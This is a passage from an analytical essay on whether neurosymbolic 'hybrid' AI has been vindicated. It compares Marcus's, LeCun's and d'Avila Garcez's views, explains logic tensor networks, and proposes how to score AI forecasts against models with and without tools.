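A stricter meaning of "hybrid" is a fixed pipeline, in which engineers decide in advance what the symbolic part does. The planning loop with a validator works this way, as did AlphaGeometry. A system by Jiayuan Mao also uses a fixed pipeline, in which a neural network recognizes objects in a picture and a symbolic program answers questions such as whether the rubber ball is behind the green cube. Mao told Scientific American that a pure network would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99 percent accuracy, while the hybrid needed a tenth as many and reached 92 percent with a hundredth as many. Here the symbolic part reduces the training data needed, a benefit that comparisons of finished chatbots don't measure.

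In the strictest sense, a hybrid has symbolic structure inside the network. *Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez, 2025) defines the field by a repeated cycle in which one algorithm turns rules into a network and another extracts rules from the trained network. One of its examples is the rule that if X is bigger than Y and Y is bigger than Z, then X is bigger than Z. A network might learn this from pictures of towers, but once the rule has been extracted, it applies to towers of any height and to numbers.

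Rules can also shape the training. Logic tensor networks, for example, give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Suppose a network gives 0.9 to "7 is greater than 5", 0.8 to "5 is greater than 3" and 0.3 to "7 is greater than 3". In one common form of this logic, the first two statements together have a truth of 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. The third falls short of that by 0.4, so the rule that the first two imply the third is 0.6 true for these numbers. Training adjusts the network to reduce the shortfall, but Belle and Marcus acknowledge that a network may still break such rules after training.

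Texts from before 2023 mostly contradict critics' suspicion that skeptics adopted the loosest meaning of "neuro-symbolic" only after tools became popular. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey, defined the field broadly as bringing the neural and symbolic traditions together, though it described questions of representation as often central. *The Next Decade in AI* included both networks that implement symbols internally and mixtures of networks and symbolic systems. AI21 Labs called its calculator-equipped product neuro-symbolic in early 2022, and Marcus's own definition later that year covered any system with both neural and symbolic components.

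The expected division of labor has changed. In the 2018 paper that he quotes in his own defense, Marcus proposed that deep learning classify what a system perceives and that symbolic systems do the reasoning. Mao's system and AlphaGeometry fit that description. In the most striking recent work, the roles are closer to the reverse. According to Levent Alpöge, Claude proposed the chain of theta lifts in their proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Lean then checked the proof.

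The verdict therefore depends on what "hybrid" means. If a model that calls programs counts, hybrids are everywhere and the advice to build them was sound, but the claim that they are necessary becomes almost impossible to test, because nearly every AI product runs inside ordinary software. The record is mixed for fixed pipelines. They are very useful where results must be certain, but newer models can do without them on many tasks that once seemed to need them. The record does not yet vindicate the call for symbolic structure inside the network. Marcus wrote that neurosymbolic AI was "quietly winning", but five months later, in December 2025, d'Avila Garcez, who wants much the same thing, wrote that the industry's leaders had not adopted it as mainstream. He also considers extracting knowledge from a large language model daunting, if not impossible.

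The use of rules in training is a borderline case. Marcus counted DeepSeek-R1 as a success for neurosymbolic methods because its developers used a "rule-based reward system" to check some of its answers during training. The rules helped to produce R1, but they are not part of the finished model, which answers questions without them. D'Avila Garcez similarly notes that writing a neural network in Python does not make it neurosymbolic, though he does count a model that generates code and then has it executed.

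### Skeptics who want a different remedy

Someone can accept the criticism of language models without endorsing symbolic methods. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in 2018 that Marcus's critique was "mostly wrong". Marcus notes that LeCun later came to similar conclusions about language models, including that they are not an adequate route to AGI. But according to Scientific American, LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn.

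LeCun proposes a different kind of network, which would learn from video and other sensory data, predict what happens next in terms of abstract features rather than individual pixels or words, and choose actions by trying them out in this learned model of the world. Like Marcus, he thinks that language models lack a proper world model, but he wants a network to learn one, while Marcus wants one with explicit symbols.

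Evidence of a defect therefore can't show which remedy is right. When a chatbot loses track of who is in the boat in a river-crossing puzzle, LeCun and Marcus can both claim support. If a network of LeCun's kind solved such problems without symbolic parts, their shared diagnosis would look right, but Marcus's remedy would look unnecessary. Opinion in the field leaned toward Marcus in 2025. Scientific American reports that when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its members, the vast majority doubted that neural networks alone could match human intelligence, and most thought a lot of symbolic AI would be necessary. The survey measured expectations, and it predates the olympiad medals and nearly all of the mathematics of 2026. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling considers the whole argument a distraction. She told the magazine "I'm a magpie", meaning that she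 will use anything that makes her robots better.

### Should the model or the system count?

A test can fairly allow or forbid tools, depending on what the examiner wants to know. A bookkeeper may use a calculator because the job is to get the accounts right, but a teacher who wants to know whether a child can do long division takes the calculator away.

The comparison is less straightforward when the tool does more than arithmetic. Belle and Marcus describe asking ChatGPT for the distance from Chicago to Tokyo with a connection to Wolfram Alpha, a program that looks up facts and calculates. The model only has to translate the question, and the program does the rest. In the Hanoi example, the model has to write the method itself, and Lean does even less toward finding a proof. An overall score for the system doesn't show these differences in how much the tool contributes.

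A fair rule is to judge each forecast by the kind of system it was about, and to apply that rule to both failures and successes. Marcus cites Apple's puzzle experiment, which banned tools, as evidence against language models, so he must also accept good results without tools as evidence in their favor. Likewise, a defender of neural networks can't answer a complaint about hallucination by citing a chatbot that looks everything up.

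| Claim | What to score | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling language models will not be enough for AGI | Models made larger, with no new technique | Such a model reaching human-like flexibility |
| Reliable reasoning needs symbolic parts | The model alone | Consistent success on long, unfamiliar and renamed problems |
| Generative AI will soon lose its importance | The products people use | Continued growth |
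| Deep learning will be able to do everything | The model alone | The same failures persisting as models and training improve |
| Hand-built symbolic parts are a mistake | The same model with and without the part | A part that keeps its advantage as models improve |

The first claim still stands, as no such model exists. The second is now much weaker for planning and mathematics, though no model is close to perfect. Marcus (2024) made the third in July 2024, writing in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* that generative AI "will soon flame out", though it would not disappear completely. It has not flamed out, and ChatGPT, his main example, is still growing more capable. The forecast was about a technology that the public was using, so it should be judged against the whole system, and calling the newer products hybrids doesn't make it correct.

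The fourth claim, which Hinton made to Hao in 2020, sets no date, so present failures can't refute it. Forecasts with dates are easier to judge, and some optimistic ones have failed too. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) recalls that in April 2024 Musk expected AI to be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Musk now expects AI to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars against each forecast, and Musk did not respond. The fifth claim, Sutton's, holds up well for elaborate coding harnesses but poorly for proof checkers, if a checker counts as the kind of part he meant.

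Some results can't be scored without more information. The day after OpenAI released its 722 mathematics papers, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the system might be a real step toward AGI or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data, with no value outside mathematics. He asked whether the model had written its proofs in one go or gone back and forth with Lean, and how often it had failed. Three days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) answered part of this. The model had produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9 percent. Each result took on average about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, very roughly $100 to $1,000, which rules out a swarm of 10,000 agents. Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving general statements rather than finding single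 exceptions.

Leech and colleagues also report that 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. The other 58 percent presumably did not depend on a final check in Lean, which suggests that the model can do much of this work alone. But OpenAI might have used Lean heavily in training or during the search for a proof. It published prompts and summaries of the attempts for only ten results. Marcus was right that outsiders can't tell how much the checker contributed, so he can't count the result as a win for hybrids.

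Marcus has proposed tests that avoid some of these problems. With the policy researcher Miles Brundage, he listed ten challenges for AI to meet by the end of 2027, some that ordinary people could meet and some that only exceptional people could. In *‘Not on the Best Path’*, he described to Hoffmann a test he proposed in 2014, in which a system watches a new film and answers questions about it, such as why a character lied or why a line is funny. He said he would be impressed by a system that could do this with films outside its training data. Running the test twice, once with tools and once without, would give better evidence about hybrids. If the system passed only with tools, the result would support his call for hybrids. A pass by the model alone would count against the claim that understanding a story requires explicit symbols.
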